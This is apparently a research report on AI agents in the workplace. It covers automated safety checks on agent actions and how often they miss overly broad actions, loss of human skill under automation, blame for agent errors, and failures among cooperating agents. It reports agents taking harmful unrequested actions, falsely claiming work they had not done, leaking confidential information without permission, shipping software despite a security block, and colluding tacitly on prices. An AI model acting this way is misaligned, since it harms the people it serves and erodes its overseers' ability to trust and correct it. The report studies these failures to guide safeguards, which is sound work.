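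Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3 percent of those with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the sessions. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

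Another test had a very different result, though the account of it is second-hand. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment in which auto mode, used with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to block 115 of 142 actions (81 percent) that went beyond what the agent should have done. It also wrongly blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. The results most likely differ because Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, while this test included actions that were only too broad, such as changing more items than the task required. Overly broad actions are harder to judge and may be more typical of what goes wrong in an office.

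The difference matters for the reviewer with 200 actions a day. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its experiment, so this example assumes 5 percent. An automated check that catches 89 percent of harmful actions would flag about 13 actions a day, which she could examine in 40 minutes, and would miss roughly one harmful action every two days. With the rates from the other test, it would flag about 40 actions a day, take two hours of her time and miss 3 of the day's 4 harmful actions. A company should measure detection and false-alarm rates on its own work before relying on such a check.

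Automated review still requires human attention. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. The study found no evidence that AI review eliminates the problem of having too many pull requests to review, and its interviews suggest that teams adopt it because they already have that problem. Adding more automated reviewers does not necessarily help, because several may make the same mistake.

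For routine commands, the evidence favours an automated check over a person who answers dozens of requests an hour. It doesn't support removing human review where a mistake could do serious harm, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. People should have few enough of these reviews to do each one properly. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and track the code that nobody has read.

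## Lost skills, strain and misplaced blame among workers

A company that leaves routine checks to software still needs people to review the few cases where a mistake could do serious harm. These reviewers have to understand the work well enough to judge it, but working with AI agents can weaken that understanding. It can also strain workers and leave them blamed for errors they could hardly have prevented.

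### The better the machine, the less practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people make unreliable backups for machines. It discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over.

She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the plant demands more skill than usual.

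An operator who takes over without warning may not know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but she has to act without that preparation.

The same problem can arise in an accounts department that receives 40 invoices a day. If the agent misreads one invoice in ten, the clerk corrects four a day and stays in practice. If it misreads one in 500, she corrects one about every two and a half weeks. The company is better off with the second agent, but the clerk is less prepared when an error occurs. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

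Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turned a version of this argument into an economic model. A company has an automated checker and pays for practice that keeps its staff able to spot errors. The better the checker, the fewer errors remain for skilled staff to find while it works, so the company gets less for its spending on practice and cuts back. In their numerical example, a company with a very good checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it fails. For a company with a weaker checker, detection falls from 86.8 percent to 75 percent. The gap between the two companies after the failure then shrinks to 6 points within ten periods as staff regain their skills.

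These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from real companies. The model is useful because skills decline in it without anyone being careless. The company foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker lowers its expected costs overall. That may be reasonable for a company that bears all the losses from its errors, but less so for one whose errors mostly hurt customers.

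### Lost, never learned or not used

A clerk who checked invoices for ten years may lose the skill after two years of accepting the agent's entries, and one who joins after the agent arrived may never learn it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. A clerk who still has the skill may also not use it, because automation bias leads her to accept the agent's answer before forming her own.

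A company can tell these problems apart by testing its clerks without the agent. A clerk who does well alone but misses errors when the agent is running still has the skill. If a clerk does badly alone, only an earlier test can show whether she ever did better. A clerk who never learned the work needs teaching, while one who has stopped using her judgement needs a reason to form her own view first. One problem can also lead to another, because a skill that someone stops using will eventually fade.

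### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the video. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations performed without AI. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced AI software to 22.4 percent afterward, a drop of about one-fifth.

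A loss of skill among doctors would explain the decline, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients or the doctors' effort may have changed over the same months. Doctors may also have kept their skill but searched the screen less actively. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* leaves open whether changes in focus or gaze explain the decline.

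A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
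| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The doctors in the 2025 study were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this explains why the two studies had different results. If so, the decline may be temporary.

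But the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for this group is also wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of AI's benefit came from finding small growths, so relying on it might do the most harm there.

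Sánchez calls the evidence for lost skill a signal rather than a demonstration, which is a fair reading of both studies. The same review reports that AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in the randomised trial. A hospital that always has AI available may therefore benefit overall, and a loss of unaided skill would matter mainly when the software is off or wrong. These tools only mark an image for a doctor who still does the whole examination, whereas an agent that does the task itself leaves people with much less practice.

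### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to receive AI help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial, run through Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

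PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the other group 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points instead of 17, which doesn't change the conclusion. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor needs most when an agent's code is wrong. The AI group was not significantly faster.

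The likely reason is that people learn from their mistakes. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while a typical participant with AI ran into one. Scores within the AI group varied widely depending on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
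| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored far higher than those who handed it the whole task, and took just two and a half minutes longer. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more, so the table doesn't prove that changing how people use the assistant would raise their scores.

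The trial lasted about an hour and tested a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user. The participants also had less reason to learn the library than if their job had required it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used a real coding agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Their advantage mostly disappeared when everyone had to extend their game without the agent.

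A further analysis compared students whose first versions were equally good and found that the agent users did worse at extending them. This comparison may be unfair, because a student who wrote good code with only a chatbot was probably a stronger programmer to begin with, but the gap in understanding doesn't depend on it.

Beginners using the agent also produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but they understood it less well. A manager who judges new employees by their output would not notice the difference. The students preferred the agent, even though many knew they understood less.

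Other experiments suggest the effect extends beyond programming. In one comparison from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help later solved 78 percent of problems without it, compared with 85 percent in a control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

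AI help does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find people do better while they have AI help, but their later unaided ability is either unchanged or lower. The outcome varies substantially with how people interact with the tool, and the paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments with programmers and puzzles are good evidence that a person can complete a task with AI and learn little from it, but none of them followed employees for the months or years it takes to learn an occupation.

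### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba ran a field experiment in which customer-service workers supervised an AI agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the agent, which answered standard questions that made up less than 10 percent of all chats. These workers could watch the agent and take over, and software alerted them when a chat was going badly. They handled all other chats themselves.

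The agent's chats were shorter, but customers rated them much lower. When the agent could not handle a chat, a worker could usually step in and preserve the quality of service. Workers did less well when a customer's frustration had prompted the software to call them in. In these chats, they sent fewer messages and did less to look for information and propose solutions.

Here, people seem to have put less of their own judgement into work that an agent had started. But angry customers are harder to help, and a worker may reasonably conclude that little can be done. The pay scheme probably doesn't explain the difference, because the company paid for both kinds of rescue in the same way.

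Workers with the agent gave more attention to the chats they handled alone and switched away from them less often, and the quality of those chats improved. The experiment lasted only 17 days, too short to measure a loss of skill. Wang, Zhu and their co-authors suggest that people who only supervise agents could lose skills over time, but did not test this.

### Where the strain comes from

An agent can make a job less stressful by taking over part of the workload, as seems to have happened with some of Alibaba's chats, but this depends on which tasks are left for the worker.

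Suppose a support team receives 100 requests a day, of which 80 take five minutes each and 20 take twenty minutes, for an average of eight minutes. If an AI agent takes all the easy requests, the remaining ones average twenty minutes. A manager who keeps the old target of eight minutes per request is now asking the workers to go two and a half times as fast, perhaps without realising it. The workers have also lost the easy requests that gave them a break between hard ones.

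Supervising several agents creates a different kind of pressure. If each agent needs attention 10 percent of the time, ten agents would fill a person's whole day. Problems arise well before that, because agents may need attention at the same moment. If their needs are independent, two or more will need help at once about 8 percent of the time with five agents and about 26 percent of the time with ten. Their needs may not be independent, since a shared cause such as a software outage may stop all of them together.

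Correcting an agent's work can also take more effort than doing the work. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance fell when people received computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four people who had the assistant repeatedly fix or check their code took 31 minutes on average, the longest of any group, though four people are too few for a firm conclusion.

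Supervising an automated system can be both dull and stressful. Bainbridge called monitoring an automated plant one of the worst types of job, because it is boring but carries great responsibility and gives the operator no chance to keep up the skills it requires. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues that linked a controllable process with lower stress and better health. The study could not show that control was the cause, but it is a reason to consider how much control workers have, as well as how much work.

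### When software directs physical work

If software directs machines or people's movements, its mistakes can cause injuries. La Malfa and colleagues mention a warehouse laid out mainly for robot efficiency, which could endanger the people who work there. An agent could cause harm in such a place without controlling any machine. It might use an outdated map and send a worker through an aisle where forklifts are operating. Or it might raise the hourly target whenever the team works faster, so that hurrying to meet one target leads to a higher one. These scenarios are hypothetical.

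Aviation has more experience with people who must take over a dangerous system from software. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand. Gan and Gan report that the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in operations and training, because constant use of automation does not reinforce these skills. They also cite simulator research in which pilots retained physical control of the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flying requires. Checking an agent's work is almost entirely mental, so office workers' skills may fade faster than pilots' skills.

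Practice doesn't help if there is no time to react. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should stop itself. A warehouse conveyor can do that, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its crew needs regular practice. An employer should decide which case applies before putting software in charge of physical work, and should not count a human supervisor as protection against a failure too fast for anyone to stop.

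### Blame without control

After an accident, investigators and managers often look first at the person who was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system is involved, the nearest worker takes the blame for something they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

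An approval step can put a worker in this position. The clerk who approved the cleaning contractor's bill has her name on the payment, but her employer chose the agent, designed a screen that left out February's payment and gave her dozens of bills to check that morning. If the company's inquiry stops at her approval, it will have identified the last person who could have stopped the payment but not why she didn't, and the next clerk will work under the same conditions.

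Amazon's description of the Kiro outage of December 2025 as "user error" is a recent but debatable example. If its employees' account is right, the phrase directs attention to one engineer and away from the company's decision to give its agent an engineer's permissions. But Elish's idea applies only to people who had little control, and the engineer may have had a real chance to refuse, because Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

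One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the worker could see the action, recognise that it was wrong, react in time and make the agent stop. A worker who could do all four and ignored the problem fairly bears some of the blame. But if the employer had made any of them impossible, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the arrangement. This test concerns fairness inside a company, and courts may divide legal liability differently.

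Alibaba's workers faced a mild version of the problem. Each of the agent's chats had a designated worker who remained responsible for completing it, even if she took over only after the agent had annoyed the customer. The company paid for these chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus it paid for other work. This would have protected workers from losing pay over the agent's mistakes, but it also gave them less reason to rescue a chat.

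### Keeping people able to take over

Regular work without the agent is the oldest remedy for lost skills. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The evidence that practice matters is fairly good. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted manual performance better than total flying experience did. The study was observational, and it does not show how much manual practice a clerk who processes invoices would need.

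Encouraging people to practise is not enough. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to fly manually, but three years later government auditors found that it was poorly placed to determine how often they did. By contrast, America's nuclear regulator requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Companies could similarly require people who supervise agents in high-risk work to spend a minimum number of hours doing that work themselves. Output would be slower during those hours, and some customers may get worse service than the agent would have given them.

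Skill checks show whether the practice works. Reactor operators take an operating test every year. An employer could have a clerk check invoices with known errors without the agent, and record both the errors she finds and the correct invoices she rejects, since a clerk who rejected everything would find every error. The test must exclude AI because two people can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has learned from it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes this point. It followed 10,419 competitive programmers, and its results are consistent with AI-free contests identifying those who had learned. The employer still has to train anyone who fails.

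Training must also start early. Suppose a team loses 10 percent of its checking ability each month and new training takes four months to have an effect. The team takes that 10 percent loss three times before the training helps, so it must begin with about 37 percent more ability than it needs (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Gan and Gan conclude that a promise to retrain people after the software fails is no substitute for skill they already have. In their example, a company with a very good checker would pay about 15 percent more to make sure its staff could always catch at least half of all errors. The company could also tell staff to flag doubtful cases more readily during an outage. If it let false alarms rise from 5 to 20 percent, staff would detect 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5 percent, without extra training.

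Some tools could make the worker attempt the task before the agent does it. A clerk might have to enter the amount she thinks is due before she sees the agent's figure, and the software would highlight any difference. This gives her practice and makes automation bias less likely. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that help developers keep learning as they work, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents discourage users from simply pasting in a task. Both ideas fit the finding that people who stayed mentally involved learned more, but neither study tested them. Doing every routine task twice would remove most of the agent's benefit, so an employer could use such a tool for trainees and for a random sample of everyone else's work.

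Limiting the number of agents each person supervises would address the strain of overseeing many. The right limit depends on the job, because a research agent may need attention once a day and a customer-service agent every few minutes. A company could start with two agents per person and add more only while response times, missed errors and workers' reports of strain stay acceptable. It should also review the limit whenever the agents' tasks change.

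Managers should consult workers before deciding what an agent will do, since workers know which tasks taught them the job and which are only tedious. But the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the tool that taught them less, so a company that only asks employees what they like may still lose skills it needs. Workers are probably better judges of workload and of whether they can stop an agent in practice.

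Finally, workers need the right to override an agent without being punished. At Alibaba, workers who took over on their own initiative did better than those who waited until the software detected an angry customer. They chose which chats to take over, so they may have picked easier ones, but stepping in earlier plausibly helped. A worker who loses a bonus each time she stops the agent will tend to wait. Employers should therefore exclude time spent on overrides from speed targets and protect people who stop an agent in good faith, even when the agent was right. Employers can still review overrides, because a worker who constantly stops the agent may need training, or the agent may need fixing.

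## Misunderstanding and conflict between agents

A worker's right to override an agent helps only if she sees what the agent is doing. When agents pass work directly to each other, there may be no person in between to notice a mistake.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide multi-agent system failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents pursue different goals and leave some of their principals worse off than necessary. Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense, as when two sellers' agents keep prices high.

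### How a handoff goes wrong

Most companies will encounter miscoordination first, because it can happen among their own agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) points out that an HR agent processing new employees has to coordinate with IT agents that set up access and finance agents that set up payroll. For example, the HR agent might tell the others that Maria Lopez starts in sales on Monday.

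Suppose an HR agent's message about a new employee leaves out that she works three days a week. The finance agent enters forty hours, because most employees work forty. The IT agent creates an account for her, but a security agent deletes it overnight because it has no named manager. The IT agent creates it again the next morning, and the two agents keep undoing each other's work. Nobody confirms that she has a work permit, because the HR agent leaves this to the finance agent, which treats every name it receives from HR as cleared.

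The finance agent received the message but not the documents that the HR agent had read. A conventional payroll program would probably have stopped at the missing number. A language model can fill in the most likely value, which is the usual one. Because such guesses are often right, the wrong ones are hard to notice.

### A flight from the wrong airport

In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues give an example of how to expose a missing detail. A contractor asks a company chatbot to book a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot can look up the dates and the venue, but a separate agent makes the booking.

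A chatbot might pass a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as ordinary text that is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually correct, and nothing in the request contradicts it, but in this case the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

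The improved version uses what engineers call a structured handoff. The chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get the answers from the contractor. It books the flight only when the form is complete.

The form only works if the chatbot leaves a field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If it enters the head office's airport as a guess, the form looks complete and the mistake is even harder to spot. A company could reduce this risk by requiring a source for each value, such as the contractor's message or the staff directory. A form also covers only the details its designer thought of. If the contractor had mentioned using a wheelchair, a form without a field for this would have left it out, so the chatbot should send the original message along with the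 form.

### What goes wrong most often

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known classification of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did and wrote, from seven popular software frameworks for running several agents. They identified 14 types of failure, in three groups, with the help of six expert annotators. The first version of the paper used just over 200 traces, and a later one used 1,642. Different figures appear for the same work because some sources, such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still use the earlier percentages.

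| Group | Examples | Share, first version | Share, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or its assigned role | 42% | about 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification | 37% | about 32% |
| Verification | The agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or not at all | 21% | about 24% |

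Misunderstandings between agents account for about a third of the failures, not a third of all tasks. Better communication between agents would probably leave most failures in place, since the largest group concerns how the system was set up. But the groups overlap. Maria Lopez's unchecked work permit would probably count as a verification failure, although it arose from a misunderstanding about who would check it.

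Reid and colleagues also write that roughly one in three failures is miscoordination between agents, but they take this figure from Cemri and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. The traces come from GPT-4-generation models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but the proportions may differ for current agents.

### Two agents against one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents would do better than one agent doing all the work, using 652 programming tasks based on real open-source software.

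Each task asks for two new features. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of the tasks the researchers' own solutions change the code in conflicting ways. Each of two agents sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but they can message each other at any time. Software then merges the two copies and tests both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

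Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same model. The average drop across five models was smaller, about 30 percent, partly because the weakest models also did badly alone.

Larger teams did worse still. On a sample of 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6 percent with two agents, 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success as in the two-agent runs, about 57 percent of three-agent runs and 47 percent of four-agent runs would succeed. The actual rates were well below that, so coordination probably got harder too. However, the sample was small, and its tasks were evidently easier than the full set.

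The agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages made their changes less likely to clash when merged, but pairs that could exchange them did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. Two office agents could make a similar mistake when preparing a customer's quotation, if one enters prices including tax and the other calculates discounts on prices without it.

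The researchers also examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other acted as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent had not done what it promised. For example, one agent reported adding a check to the program, but the check was missing after the merge. The remaining 26 percent were communication breakdowns, such as a direct question that got no answer.

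This experiment does not show that teams of agents always do worse. The agents could not see each other's files, whereas a company can let its agents see changes as they are made. The experiment also did not compare different ways of organising a team, such as putting one agent in charge. The models are from 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date. The comparison with a single agent is still fair, because an employer can always choose to use one instead of a team. If two jobs change the same files, one agent should do both unless the company has tested a team and found that it does better.

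### Newer models still fail to ask

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in 488 scenarios. Each agent had its own documents and permissions and could reach the others only by message. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios and had different interests in others. The study recorded more than 2,500 runs and identified 20 kinds of failure.

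Even when they shared a goal, the agents often contacted no other agent. Whether an agent asked for a document depended mainly on whether its instructions identified the agent that had it. In one legal task, an agent stated that an expert's report was "not provided", but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Agents in charge of a task also submitted the final work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

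Sometimes the right information reached an agent but had no effect. In one software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and gave the verdict "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped the software anyway. The verdict was only a message, and nothing in the system enforced it.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This is compatible with a suggestion by Khatua and colleagues that agents cooperate badly because their training makes them resist claims they can't verify, since an agent can disregard a colleague's report or accept it without checking. In both cases, a person or a program has to do the checking.

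Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their results concern which failures occur, not how often. They also used automated analysis to label most of the runs, with people checking the labels as far as possible. Their study can therefore show that many of the same problems remain in newer models, but not whether those models cooperate better than the ones in CooperBench.

### When agents want different things

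Agents working for one employer can have conflicting goals if each serves a different department. Suppose a company lets five departments' agents share 1,000 paid database searches a day. Each agent needs 200 to do its job, but would do it slightly better with 300. If the first three take 300 each, the fourth gets the last 100 and the fifth gets none. Two departments then have no usable result, even though each agent acted sensibly given its own task.

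Reid and colleagues describe a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which several language models drew on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that renews itself if the users leave enough. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used it up in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. In an office, the remedy can be as simple as software that gives each department a fixed number of searches, such as 200, and releases unused ones in the afternoon, so that the outcome no longer depends on the agents' restraint.

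A buyer and a supplier have different interests, but both can lose out if the agents negotiating for them miss a beneficial trade. Suppose that getting an order ten days earlier is worth $3,000 to the buyer and would cost the supplier $1,000. If the supplier delivers earlier and the price goes up by $2,000, each side gains $1,000. An agreement without this trade may be within both sides' limits, but they would miss a combined gain of $2,000.

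In contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran between AI agents, 73 of 175 valid agreements (42 percent) could have been better for at least one side without being worse for the other. Negotiations with four agents also scored lower than those with two. Human negotiators miss such improvements too, so the result does not show that agents are worse at this than people. But a company is unlikely to notice the loss, because it sees only a valid contract.

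A satisfactory agreement can also hide an agent's failure to protect its principal's interests. In a dispute over a service outage, the customer's and the supplier's agents filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But during the talks, the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the outage without permission. This might weaken the supplier's position in its next dispute.

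In another scenario, a merchant's agent said an item would be back in stock in 18 days, although a warehouse record showed units available. The shopping agent noted the contradiction but gave up on the purchase instead of pressing the merchant. A company that tests its negotiating agent should therefore check whether it kept secrets and used what it knew, as well as whether it reached a deal.

### Prices that stay high without an agreement

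Pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging any messages. Suppose two online sellers each buy an item for $6, charge $10 and sell 50 a day, each making a daily profit of $200. If one cuts its price to $9 and the other takes a day to respond, the first sells 80 that day and earns $240. Once the other matches the price, each sells 52 a day and earns $156. The seller that cut its price gains $40 on the first day, then earns $44 a day less than it did when both charged $10.

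If the competitor's agent matches the price cut within an hour, the one-time gain is less than $2. An agent that adjusts prices according to profit may then settle on $10, which economists call tacit collusion. The sellers' customers pay higher prices, and investigators have no conversation between the agents to find.

The strongest real-world evidence comes from older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted algorithmic pricing. The programs could not communicate directly. However, they did not use language models, and the study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

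The evidence is mixed on whether agents built on language models collude on prices. Reid and colleagues also cite a simulation in which such agents arrived at prices above the competitive level. But in the markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues set up, no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it. With such instructions, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. The results of the simulations may differ because of the agents' instructions or how much they could learn about each other's prices. Tacit collusion is therefore a real possibility, but not one to expect from every pricing agent, and the choice of model seems to matter.

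A company loses money from most failures of its agents, so it has a reason to look for them. But it makes money when its agents collude, so a marketplace or a regulator has to look for collusion.

### What one employer can do

Reid and colleagues sort safeguards by who can apply them. They distinguish agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations that have agreed on rules, and agents in open environments such as the public internet, where no one is in charge. A single employer has the most options because it can change every agent and the software that connects them.

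As a first step, ordinary software can enforce the required fields in handoffs between agents. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at each handoff, including whether required information is present and whether names and other details stay consistent from one handoff to the next. These checks would catch an empty airport field, but not a wrong airport that appears consistently. *Maat* matches its checks to several of the failures that Cemri and colleagues identified, but describes the match as conceptual, so it doesn't prove that the checks prevent those failures.

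A company can also instruct agents to ask when information is missing. In CooperBench, however, runs with clashing changes had a higher ratio of questions to plans than runs without them. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a result of trouble rather than its cause, but they also found that many went unanswered. The harness should therefore make the agent wait for an answer, and pass the question to a person if none arrives within a set time. Waiting delays work, so the company needs to decide which details an agent may fill in with a default value.

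Assigned roles prevent agents from undoing each other's work or each expecting the other to do a check. In the HR example, only one agent should be able to create or delete accounts, and the new employee's record should name who confirms the work permit. If the permit field is empty, payroll should not start. Agreeing on roles early seems to help. In CooperBench, changes clashed in 29 percent of runs where an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 52 percent of other runs. The agents were not randomly assigned to plan, so planning may not explain the whole difference, but a harness can easily require a plan.

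A lock is a software rule that lets only one agent change a file at a time. It stops agents from overwriting each other, but the others have to wait, and a lock left behind by a crashed agent can block them all unless it expires. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists delays from competing for locks and clashes between simultaneous writes among the problems reported with agents' databases. Smaller locks, which cover only part of a file, reduce the waiting. For example, the two agents working on a quotation could lock separate sections, though they could still treat tax differently.

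To catch that error, somebody has to check the finished quotation against the customer's request. Checking each agent's section separately isn't enough, because each could be correct by its own rules. When an agent's job is to check something, the system should enforce its verdict. The release software should have blocked every release while the security agent's "BLOCK" was in place, unless a named person overruled it.

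### Rules that several organisations share

A company can lose control over part of a system without noticing. For example, a customer may send their own agent to deal with the company's customer service agent, and the company can neither see nor change the instructions of the customer's agent. Such interactions between agents are still at an early stage among businesses. Reid and colleagues report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but that people currently represent the suppliers.

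Organisations whose agents deal with each other need to agree on what words mean, because even a correctly completed form can be misread. If a contract gives 1 June as the delivery date, the supplier's agent may take this as the day the goods leave the warehouse and the buyer's agent as the day they arrive. A shared protocol can require a date in that field but can't show which meaning each side intended. The organisations should define such terms in advance, and both agents should restate the full terms before committing. Some agents in tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues did this without a rule requiring it, comparing their terms line by line before filing.

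Each agent also needs a verifiable identity that links it to the organisation responsible for it, and current proof of what it may agree to. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During several days of negotiation, its employer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before signing would have prevented this. A cooling-off period would have given the employer time to cancel, though it would also delay every valid deal.

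When something goes wrong, neither side can simply reverse the transaction, so the agreement should specify who decides disputes and on what evidence. Each organisation can keep a log of its own agents' actions and sign it cryptographically, so others can detect later changes. A signature proves which organisation made the record, but not that the record is true. People also resolve disputes more slowly than agents act, so the supplier may have shipped the goods long before anyone rules on the contract.

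Good market rules can remove the need to catch dishonest agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran sealed-bid auctions in which the highest authorised bid won. Agents that tried to deceive others lost to honest ones that bid the most they were allowed to. Such rules are much harder to design for a contract with many terms than for a simple sale.

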